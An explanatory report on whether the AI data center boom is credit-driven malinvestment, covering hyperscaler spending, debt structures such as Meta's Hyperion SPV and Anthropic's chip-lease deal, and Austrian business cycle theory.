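# Is the AI Data Center Boom a Credit-Driven Malinvestment, and What Would a Bust Mean?

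## What is being built, and what do "malinvestment" and "bust" mean?

The AI data center boom is the surge in spending on the buildings, power equipment and chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It accelerated after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and American firms account for most of it. The five largest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, cloud companies known as hyperscalers. Their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025.

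At first the companies paid for this mostly out of their own cash flow. Since 2025 a growing share of the money has come from lenders, which has revived an old argument about whether cheap credit leads businesses to build the wrong things. Economists of the Austrian school, following Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, call the result malinvestment. Other economists see the boom as a race between rivals, ordinary speculation, or a reasonable bet on a fast-improving technology.

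### The campus and the supply chain

A data center starts with land and a grid connection. The connection is often harder to get, since grid capacity and permits can take several years. The costly parts of the building are the systems that distribute power and remove heat. The building holds racks, which are cabinets of servers, and the servers contain the chips. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, and moving air can cool it. A current AI rack can draw well over 100 kilowatts, so operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips to cool them. Many older data centers cannot support AI racks without extensive rebuilding.

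Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculated the cost of one such site, a campus for training, which is the computing that produces a model (inference is the computing that runs the model for users). The campus draws 200 megawatts (MW), about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. For every 1.2 watts that enter the site, 1 watt reaches the computers and the rest goes mainly to cooling. That leaves about 167 MW for computing, enough for about 1,170 of Nvidia's current racks. At 72 chips per rack, the campus holds roughly 84,000 chips.

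| Part of the campus | How the figure arises | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center building | 200 MW at $11 million per MW | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Power: substations, transmission, grid connection | Estimate for the whole site | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment | 70% of capacity (140 MW) at $40 million per MW | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Total | | $8.2 billion | 100% |

Land has no line of its own. Scaled up, the total comes to $41 billion per gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW.

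The split matters because the parts wear out at different speeds. Alphabet's spending divides in nearly the same way. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35 percent went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. So two-thirds of the money in a campus has to earn its return within about six years, while a railroad company laying track in the 1870s had decades.

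*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces the industries that connect AI chips to the people who use AI. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips in the United States. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea manufacture most of them. Server makers such as Dell and SuperMicro build the chips into racks, partly in Asia and Mexico. Cloud companies buy and house the racks, then rent out the computing power by the hour or under long contracts. Their customers include AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most advanced models. The labs sell subscriptions to people and businesses, and charge software developers by the amount of text a model processes.

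In practice, these categories overlap. Google co-designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and has its own AI lab, while Meta builds data centers mainly for its own apps. Property developers and investment funds own some of the buildings and lease them to the cloud companies. A newer group of firms, called neoclouds, rents out AI chips and little else, and usually borrows heavily to buy them. CoreWeave is the best known of these.

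The customer at the end of this chain pays the lab, and the lab pays the cloud company. The cloud company usually has to pay for chips and concrete years before the customer's money arrives. The bond manager PIMCO therefore treats businesses and their applications as the "ultimate source of demand", on which the return to every other layer depends.

### How much the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest company forecasts, from the end of October 2026, for four of the five hyperscalers, leaving out Oracle. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The forecasts total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Spending in the third quarter passed $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

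Other totals are larger or smaller, mostly because they count different things. Van Nieuwerburgh's September revision of the same paper adds Oracle and projects more than $800 billion. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the total for the largest American technology companies at $670 billion and the worldwide total, including governments, at almost $1 trillion. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, Wang and Chen (2026) cite a Goldman Sachs model meant to isolate AI. Former White House AI czar David Sacks gave the G20 a figure for the United States, according to the Free Press Journal's *US AI Infrastructure Investment Set To Surpass $1.4 Trillion Next Year* (2026).

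| Source | 2026 | 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, from company forecasts (October) | $720–740 billion | No company figures yet | All capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
| Van Nieuwerburgh (September) | Over $800 billion | – | The same four and Oracle |
| PIMCO, analysts' consensus (May) | Nearly $690 billion | $870 billion | The five largest hyperscalers |
| Goldman Sachs, in Wang and Chen (May) | About $765 billion | – | AI-related capex only, from a model |
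| Sacks, in the Free Press Journal (September) | $800 billion | $1.4 trillion | AI infrastructure in the United States |

The companies' capex totals cover everything they build, whether or not it relates to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, which also sells plenty of ordinary computing. The totals can also understate AI spending, because a company that rents a data center may report little or no capex for it. Meta is taking only a 20 percent stake in two campuses in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease them once they open. Alphabet had signed $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun, in addition to $924 billion in future purchase commitments.

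The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion. That figure is a guess, but it is clear enough that spending will rise. PIMCO's $870 billion estimate is probably too low because it dates from May, when analysts expected all five hyperscalers together to spend less in 2026 than four of them alone now forecast.

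### Bigger than the railroads?

Comparisons with earlier booms nearly always use investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Many of the shares in recent reports come from a paper by Van Nieuwerburgh, whose March and September drafts give different figures. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports the September figures for railroads and telecom. Xu's (许) *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese account of an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, reports those for electrification and highways.

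| Boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | About 1.1% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | About 0.5% |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |

The AI figure in the March draft is easy to reproduce. Announced and planned projects could add up to 200 GW of US data center capacity. At $41 billion per GW, that would cost $8.2 trillion, or a little over $1 trillion a year for eight years. If nominal GDP grows 5 percent a year, this spending would average 2.8 percent of GDP.

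In September Van Nieuwerburgh lowered his forecast of the capacity that developers will finish by 2032 to 183 GW, but the projected cost rose to $10.3 trillion, mainly because it now includes spending before the end of 2032 on another 118 GW that opens later. He also now assumes that the cost of a campus rises by about 4 percent a year. GDP growth has only a modest effect on the share. Xu estimates that 5 percent growth before inflation would bring it down to about 3.5 percent, and that an AI-driven productivity boom with 4 percent real growth would bring it to about 3 percent.

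The historical figures are less reliable. The revision raised the telecom estimate from 0.8 to 1.1 percent without changing the years covered, so either the data or what the author counted must have changed. It also halved the electrification estimate. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said in October that the historical estimates rest on different bases, and that the railroad share may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. This complicates the headline comparison because the AI figure includes chips, which are arguably the rolling stock of a data center, the shorter-lived equipment that runs on the fixed plant. Without computing equipment, AI's share falls from 3.63 percent to about 1.2 percent, roughly half the railroad share.

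Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reproduced the September figures in a chart that labels them peak shares, though they are averages over many years. Single-year peaks can be far higher. An investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts railroads at 6.0 percent of GDP in 1870 and telecom at 1.2 percent in 2000.

The AI share is also a projection, and most of that spending has yet to happen. Carnegie's $670 billion for 2026 equals about 2 percent of American GDP, but the companies build abroad too. The research group Epoch AI puts roughly 70 percent of hyperscaler capex in the United States, so the four companies' American spending in 2026 is nearer 1.5 percent of GDP, before adding Oracle, the neoclouds and independent developers. AI has therefore already passed the telecom boom on any of the published figures. Whether it passes the railroads depends on future spending and on whether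 the railroad total includes trains.

None of these shares measures how much the boom adds to GDP, because imports do not count as domestic output. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the boom contributed less to American growth in 2025 than one would expect from the investment figures, because so much of the hardware is imported.

### Malinvestment, overinvestment, bubble, correction, bust

"Bubble" and "malinvestment" have different meanings, and different evidence is relevant to each. People who apply either word to the boom often mean only that it will end badly.

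Overinvestment means investing more than the return to society justifies, whatever the cause. If two cloud companies each expect to win the same customers, and each builds a campus when one would have been enough, they have overinvested, even if both paid in cash and interest rates were at the right level.

Malinvestment, in the Austrian sense, is investment in the wrong kinds of capital because an expansion of credit has distorted interest rates. Idle data centers would be good evidence of overinvestment, but to show malinvestment one would also have to show that distorted credit led to their construction. The term also concerns what gets built more than how much. Total investment could be reasonable while too much of it went into data centers and too little into housing, for example.

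A price bubble concerns what investors pay for an asset. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B. F is the fundamental value, meaning the cash the asset should earn in future, discounted for time and risk. B is the rest of the price, which people pay because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Nobody observes F, so an analyst who finds a large gap between price and estimated value may have found a bubble, or may have underestimated how fast the company will grow. Bubbles and overbuilding often occur together, but either can occur alone, so a bubble in the shares of AI start-ups would not show that there are too many data centers.

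This report uses "bust" to mean a sustained fall in AI investment accompanied by defaults or forced sales, whereas a correction is only a fall in share prices. In one week of October 2026, CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value, and the yield on one of its bonds went above 15 percent, a level at which investors seriously doubt repayment. That was a correction with some alarm in the credit market rather than a bust, because the four big spenders reported record capex two weeks later.

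A technology can be as useful as its backers hoped and still be overbuilt. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that arrived much later than they had forecast. According to PIMCO, that delay was enough to destroy the capital they had invested.

An asset can also be sound when its financing is not. CoreWeave signs data center leases of 15 years or more and rents the capacity to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter terms, a mismatch that Parekh had flagged before the October sell-off. Some investors compare CoreWeave to the office-rental company WeWork, a comparison it rejects. Even if every chip in its data centers were in use today, CoreWeave could run short of cash if customers renewed at lower prices while its rent stayed the same.

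## Who is paying for the data centers, and with what kind of debt?

Until 2025 the hyperscalers could fund nearly everything they built from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its running costs. In May 2026 analysts expected the five of them together to spend almost all of that year's operating cash flow on capex, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*. Oracle's expected capex was about twice its operating cash flow, and Amazon's also exceeded its operating cash flow. Alphabet and Meta were expected to have a little left over, and only Microsoft was expected to have a comfortable margin.

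Meta's capex has since exceeded its operating cash flow, leaving free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative*, 2026). The credit rating agency S&P expects a free cash flow deficit of $22 billion for all of 2026, $71 billion in 2027 and $39 billion in 2028 (Rijo, *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*, 2026).

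A company in this position can run down its savings, sell new shares or borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, explains why most of the money has come from borrowing. It argues that AI share prices swing too much for share sales to be a dependable source of money, and that new shares dilute the existing owners. The hyperscalers also had room to borrow, because they started with much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies.

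| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold by the five hyperscalers | $20 billion | $109 billion | $228–296 billion (estimates) |
| Leases not yet on their balance sheets | – | About $660 billion (year end) | $822 billion (May) |

The change was abrupt. The companies sold about $90 billion of their 2025 bonds in the last four months of that year, and another $152 billion in bonds by mid-May 2026. The range for 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The lease figures come from the rating agency Moody's, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, and from PIMCO. Under American accounting rules, a lease becomes a liability only when it begins, so a company can sign a lease on an unfinished data center and show no debt for it.

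In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published a wider count, covering seven technology companies. They had over $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun and another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and contracts, EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The debt on their balance sheets was a little over $800 billion in the middle of the year. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

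Adding the $3 trillion to the $800 billion would overstate the companies' debt. The commitments are mostly undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 2045 counts the same as a dollar due next month. Some are also ordinary purchases, such as a contract to buy chips next year, for which no one has lent the company anything. But companies have to pay these bills whether or not AI revenue arrives, so they have less room to cut back than their debt figures suggest.

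### Six channels

Corporate bonds are the simplest form of this debt. Investors lend to the company itself, which repays them out of everything it earns. If one of Meta's data centers proves useless, Meta can still repay its bondholders from advertising revenue. Lenders therefore accept low rates. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, and the 30-year bonds paid only 0.98 percentage points more than US government debt. In February 2026 Alphabet even sold a 100-year bond.

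When a hyperscaler leases a data center, a developer or property fund takes on the debt to build it, and the hyperscaler pays rent. The landlord's lenders mainly care whether the tenant will pay. This was a problem for the AI labs OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public credit ratings in March 2026, so they mostly rented computing power from hyperscalers and in effect relied on the hyperscalers' credit. Initial leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but some now run for only four because tenants worry that the chips will become obsolete or that AI will not make money, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

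A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company created for one deal, which owns the asset and owes the debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which several investors put in some of their own money and the SPV borrows the rest. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and often adds a guarantee. Its rent pays the interest. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has promised payments much like those on a loan, but the loan is on the SPV's books.

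Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. The lender negotiates directly with the borrower and usually keeps the loan until it matures, which makes it easier to write terms for unusual projects such as a half-built data center campus. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI companies, up from almost nothing, and that AI's share of their lending had risen from less than 1 percent to almost 8 percent. They think these loans to AI companies could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

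They also found that loans to AI companies carried interest rates averaging 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark, against 6.1 for other borrowers, and ran for about the same time. So lenders seem to see AI companies as average risks, while shareholders value them as if they will earn enormous profits. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both could be right, because a lender gets back only the loan plus interest, however well the company does. The comparison probably reveals little about data centers, because the average AI loan was $169 million, about 2 percent of the cost of a 200 MW campus, and the sample includes any company that the data provider PitchBook labels "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech".

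Securitization turns a pool of rents or loans into securities that many investors can buy. This spreads the risk, but a lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to check that the borrower can repay it. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Gete and Mercader suggesting that some data center mortgage lenders now work this way, as many home lenders did before the 2008 financial crisis.

Borrowers can also offer the chips as security. This is modeled on aircraft leasing, where a lender can take back a plane and lease it to another airline, but a plane keeps its value far longer than a chip. *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), gives AI chips a useful life of four to six years and a limited resale value, and notes that lenders want much of their money back early. A few customers also usually pay all the rent. Chipmakers often reassure lenders by guaranteeing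 the chips' future value, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report.

In August 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers' new computing capacity would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 through 2028, with about $800 billion of that coming from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securitization. The bond forecast was far too low. By the estimates above, the hyperscalers will have sold at least $337 billion of bonds by the end of 2026, two years before the forecast period ends, although some of that money pays for things other than AI.

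The channels also overlap, which is one reason the published totals disagree. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its figure includes public bonds and one common type of privately sold bond but excludes other private placements. By its count, this borrowing makes up about 31 percent of new bonds from highly rated nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

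### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a 2 GW campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Its financing is the best-documented of the SPV deals and combines a lease, a guarantee and a privately sold bond.

Meta started building the data center campus in December 2024 as its sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor then sold $27.3 billion of bonds, due by 2049, to pay for the campus. The project was worth about $30.4 billion, so debt covered 90 percent of it. PIMCO's funds bought almost $18 billion of the bonds.

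Meta will be the only tenant and has signed up for five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049. Each lease lasts about as long as a generation of computing equipment, and at each renewal Meta can leave all or part of the campus. That flexibility is useful to Meta, but it would normally deter anyone lending until 2049.

The deal deals with this through a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the owners put the campus up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum:

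Meta's payment = max(0, guaranteed minimum − sale price)

Suppose the minimum were $20 billion. Meta would owe $8 billion if the campus sold for $12 billion, and nothing if it sold for $22 billion. The parties set the actual minimums high enough to repay the bonds, so lenders should get their money back whether Meta stays or goes, as long as Meta can pay. Meta also covers any construction delays and cost overruns.

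Almost none of this appears on Meta's balance sheet. A company has to record the rent for a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at a chance of 70 percent or more. It has to record the guarantee only if a payment is "probable". Meta concluded that the deal met neither test, so for now it has to record at most the first four-year lease, once that begins. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum", because Meta must either renew or risk having to pay under the guarantee, yet its accounts include neither.

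That goes slightly too far, since Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for enough. S&P relied on this possibility when it rated the bonds. An outside appraisal had valued the campus well above the guaranteed minimum, so S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee. But Meta would be most likely to leave when there was too much computing capacity, and a 2 GW data center would then be hard to sell for anything near its appraised value.

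Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but found it "especially challenging" to judge whether the SPV belonged on Meta's balance sheet. Moody's warned in February 2026 that the accounts did not match the economics of the deal, and that it might count such obligations as debt when rating the hyperscalers, IFR reported.

The bonds pay 6.58 percent, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the extra interest, which Meta pays through its rent, comes to $5.7 billion over the life of the deal. Soon after the sale the bonds rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar, which lowered the yield to 5.68 percent. Investors would apparently have accepted a lower rate for the risk, and Meta paid part of the extra interest to get a very large and unfamiliar deal done.

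Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta pays the extra interest because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and would pay less for each dollar of its profit if it looked like a utility with a lot of debt. Meta was worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so if keeping Hyperion off its balance sheet raised that value by even 0.35 percent, the gain would cover the extra interest. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe what Meta's shares would have been worth with Hyperion on the balance sheet, and investors who read the footnotes could work out the obligation for themselves.

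The SPV has $1.12 in cash available for each $1 due on its debt, according to a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper quoted in Schmedders (2026), *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Its income could therefore fall by only about 11 percent before it missed a payment. That margin would be dangerous for a hotel or a toll road, whose income fluctuates, but it is adequate for Hyperion as long as its one tenant keeps paying the fixed rent.

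In practice, the bondholders have lent to Meta. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, observes that a bond's rating follows the tenant's when a highly rated hyperscaler leases the whole campus for the life of the bond and guarantees the rent. S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+, one step below Meta. When it changed Meta's outlook to negative in October 2026, it did the same for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, an SPV that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. An investor who holds both the Louisiana and Texas bonds is therefore still exposed to Meta's credit risk on both.

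### Renting chips to Anthropic

Meta could have bought Hyperion with its own money or an ordinary bond, but Anthropic didn't have those options for its data centers. When it announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, including $34.5 billion in one deal.

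That deal pays for more than 1 GW of computing systems built around TPUs, Google's AI chips. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the SPV never owes much more than it has spent on equipment.

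Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and profits when more of them are used, promises to cover some of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
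| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the sale of the racks. The money from a sale would repay A1 and A2 first, and B would get whatever remained. If the sale didn't fully repay A1 and A2, Broadcom would cover the shortfall, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $12 billion. All $12 billion would go to A1 and A2, and Broadcom would pay them another $18 billion. The B investors would lose everything, because they would get money only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion. A1 and A2 would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom failed to pay. Used chips lose value quickly, so the B investors are mainly betting that Anthropic will keep paying.

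The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B reflects both Broadcom's backstop and A2's right to be repaid before B. Without the backstop, A2 would still have that priority and would presumably pay less than 8.5 percent. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as the most the backstop could be worth to A2's investors, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

Even this limit may not hold, because Broadcom might take over the lease to avoid a large payout, and the continuing rent could then help B as well. If so, the 8.5 percent already reflects some benefit from Broadcom, and lenders with no support at all would have asked for a higher rate. The gap also doesn't measure how likely Anthropic is to default, since B's rate depends partly on what investors think used TPUs will sell for. The lenders agreed to most of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue jumped to $47 billion in May.

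Five data center projects that will house the systems have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity for Anthropic. Each project leases its space to Fluidstack, a neocloud that rents it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Despite Google's support, the debt at Lake Mariner in New York costs 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than A2, probably because the buildings could be late and Google's promise there takes effect only when each lease starts.

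Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. The evidence was good when Epoch published the study in August, before the October sell-off in AI debt, because lenders had put up $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's rent and some fast-aging chips. But that was 13 percent of the deal, and suppliers with an interest in selling more chips supported most of the rest. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 GW of systems by 2028. That could take almost $700 billion at a similar price, and Broadcom seems unlikely to guarantee the same share. Later deals would need other guarantors or more lenders willing to trust the labs to pay.

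### More debt than the company ratios show

At the end of 2025, debt made up 25 percent of Meta's capital at book value, or 4 percent with its equity at market value. At Hyperion, debt makes up 90 percent. The gap exists partly because Meta's accounts leave out Hyperion's debt, but including it would close little of the gap. For example, if a company with $400 billion of assets and $100 billion of debt added a $30 billion campus with $27 billion of debt, its ratio of debt to assets would rise only from 25 percent to about 30 percent, because its other assets carry much less debt.

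The same averaging affects forecasts for the whole industry. Morgan Stanley expected equity, meaning the companies' own cash and money from other owners, to cover 60 percent of the $2.9 trillion, and debt to cover 40 percent. The hyperscalers mostly spend their own cash on chips and servers, while outside lenders mostly pay for buildings and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh therefore estimates that debt covers a larger share of the cost of the physical sites, 70 to 80 percent.

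The projects for Anthropic fit that estimate. They have borrowed about $10.6 million per megawatt of computing capacity. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a typical campus, the building costs about $13.2 million per megawatt of computing capacity, or $15.6 million with its power infrastructure. At those costs, debt would cover 68 to 80 percent of the total, though each site's actual cost will differ.

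Which ratio matters depends on who has promised to pay. Hyperion's lenders rely on Meta's rent and guarantee, so Meta's total obligations matter most to them. S&P compares these obligations with a year's earnings, counting leases on Meta's books much like debt. By that measure, Meta's debt was about 0.1 times its earnings in 2025, and S&P expects it to pass 1.0 as early as 2027 and reach 1.3 in 2028. That is still a modest burden for a company as profitable as Meta. The B investors in the Anthropic deal have no backing from Meta or Broadcom. If Anthropic stopped paying, they would depend on the resale price of the racks, and $30 billion of other debt would be repaid first.

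## How does Austrian theory say cheap credit causes bad investment?

Austrian business cycle theory depends on the difference between investment funded by saving and investment funded by new bank loans. An investor who buys a Meta bond gives up money that could have paid for a car or a holiday. When people save this way, they buy less, which frees workers and materials for long projects such as data centers. When a bank makes a loan, it adds a new deposit to the borrower's account, and its other customers can still spend all of theirs. A developer can use that deposit to bid for the same workers and materials, even though other buyers' demand for them hasn't fallen.

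Ludwig von Mises first set out the theory in *The Theory of Money and Credit* (1912) and expanded it in *Human Action* (1949). Friedrich Hayek developed it in *Prices and Production* (1931), and Roger Garrison restated it for modern economists in *Time and Money* (2001). It was a leading explanation of booms and slumps well into the 1930s. By the 1940s it had largely disappeared from academic economics, according to *Austrian Cycle Theory* (Wagner, 1999).

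### How new credit changes what businesses build

Mises took the idea of a natural rate of interest from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. The natural rate is the one that supply and demand would set if people lent capital goods directly, without money. It is high when people want goods soon and save little, and low when they are willing to wait. Businesses use the market rate on loans to judge which projects will be profitable. If that rate matches the natural rate, they start about as many long projects as the country has the savings to complete.

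Now suppose that banks create more credit than people have saved. Everyone who wanted to borrow at the old rate has already done so. To find new borrowers, the banks must either cut the rate or lend to riskier customers at the same rate, which Mises regarded as a disguised rate cut. Some projects that would have lost money, most of them long, now appear profitable. Mises assumed that longer methods of production yield more in total but that each extra year of waiting adds less than the one before, so the longest projects are profitable only when interest is low.

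Hayek pictured production as a series of stages running from mines through factories to shops. A lower interest rate helps most in the early stages, which are furthest from the final customer. In the AI industry, the early stages would include land, power equipment and chip factories, and the last would be selling chatbot subscriptions. Businesses in the early stages use the new credit to bid workers and materials away from businesses in the later ones.

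Mises described the mistake in terms of capital goods, such as steel and machinery. If 80 units are available each year to replace what wears out, and saving provides 20 more, businesses have 100 units to use. If their plans require 130, they are 30 units short. Lending cannot create the missing goods, so businesses bid up the price of the 100 units that exist, and some of the plans have to fail.

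Meanwhile, consumers have not chosen to put off spending. A lower rate gives them less reason to save, and workers in the booming industries have higher wages to spend. Their spending raises the price of consumer goods, which pulls workers and materials back toward the later stages of production. Builders then need bigger loans to finish what they started. According to *Economics as a Coordination Problem*, Gerald O'Driscoll's study of Hayek, repeated injections of bank credit can keep the longer projects going, but market rates rise once the injections stop or grow more slowly.

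Mises thought banks could postpone this moment only by lending at an ever faster pace, which would eventually destroy the currency. He also warned against judging credit by the interest rate alone. In the fall of 1923 the German central bank charged 90 percent, and Mises called that rate ridiculously low because prices were rising far faster.

### Two projects at two interest rates

Mises used the example of a business that earns 4 percent. Nobody would borrow at 4.5 percent to start it, but someone might at 3.5 percent, and the business would become unprofitable when the rate went back up. The effect is larger when projects differ in length. For example, a developer might have a choice between two projects that each cost 100. The value today of a future payment is the payment divided by (1 + the interest rate) once for each year until it arrives.

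| | Short project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 107 after one year | 180 after ten years |
| Value today at 7% | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| Value today at 4% | 102.9 | 121.6 |

At an interest rate of 7 percent, the short project breaks even and the long one loses 8.5. At 4 percent both are profitable, but the long one looks far better. The long project becomes the better of the two once the rate falls to just under 6 percent.

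This is because the developer can reinvest the 107 after the first year. At 7 percent for the other nine years, it grows to 197, more than the long project's 180. At 4 percent, it grows to only 152.

The long project would be the right choice if the rate fell to 4 percent because people decided to save more. But if it fell only because banks created credit, people would be no more willing to wait than before, and the developer would have chosen the wrong project.

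Suppose the developer builds it with a loan that renews every year. After two years at 4 percent, the debt is 108. If the rate then returns to 7 percent, the project is worth only 105, even if construction is on schedule. A ten-year loan fixed at 4 percent would protect the developer, who would repay 148 at the end and keep 32. But when the rate returned to 7 percent, the lender would hold a loan worth about 86 on which 108 was owed, so fixing the rate mostly shifts the loss from the developer to the lender.

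The long project can also fail without any rise in interest rates. At 4 percent, it makes money only if it costs less than 121.6. If other developers are also building, and together they push up labor and equipment prices by 22 percent, the profit disappears.

### Why Austrians oppose rescues

Mises compared businesses in a boom to a builder who overestimates the supply of bricks and lays foundations for a house too large to finish. The builder's mistake is putting too many bricks in the wrong place, rather than using too many overall, which is why Mises preferred the word "malinvestment" to "overinvestment". On this view, most of the waste happens during the boom, and the bust is when people discover it and start to repair the damage.

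Mises expected that during the repair, owners would abandon only the projects whose sales could not cover their running costs. They would keep the others open and write off the money they could not recover. Workers and materials would move to businesses with more urgent uses for them, once wages and prices had fallen far enough to make hiring profitable again.

Austrians object to rescues because new credit interrupts this process. It lets the builder keep buying bricks for the oversized house, which makes bricks more expensive for other builders. Mises Wire's *The Inevitable Bust* compares such rescues to drinking more to avoid a hangover. In a July 2026 lecture, *The Austrian Theory of the Business Cycle*, Newman argued that governments have been propping up malinvestment this way since 2008.

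In Austrian theory, an investment can be a mistake even if the asset eventually becomes useful, as defenders of a boom often say it will. Mises gave the example of an English railroad built in 1845 because of cheap credit. England might have had the capital to build it anyway by 1870 or 1880, but that did not help people in 1847, who went without whatever the same labor and iron could have made. The argument is stronger for AI chips, because most will wear out or become obsolete long before demand has had 25 years to catch up.

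In Mises's account, a boom leaves a country poorer than it could have been with the same resources, but not necessarily poorer than it was at the start. Technology and saving can advance quickly enough to outweigh the waste.

### Is there one natural rate?

The economist Piero Sraffa criticized the theory's central concept, the natural rate of interest, in a 1932 review of Hayek's book. He argued that when prices are changing, every good has its own natural rate.

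For example, suppose money earns 5 percent a year. An amount of wheat costs 100 today, and a buyer can agree now to pay 98 for the same amount next year. A farmer who sells the wheat today, lends the 100 and collects 105 next year can then buy back 7.1 percent more wheat. If copper costs 100 today and 103 next year, the same steps yield only 1.9 percent more copper. The money rate is below the natural rate for wheat and above the one for copper, so it is unclear what it would mean for banks to set it "too low".

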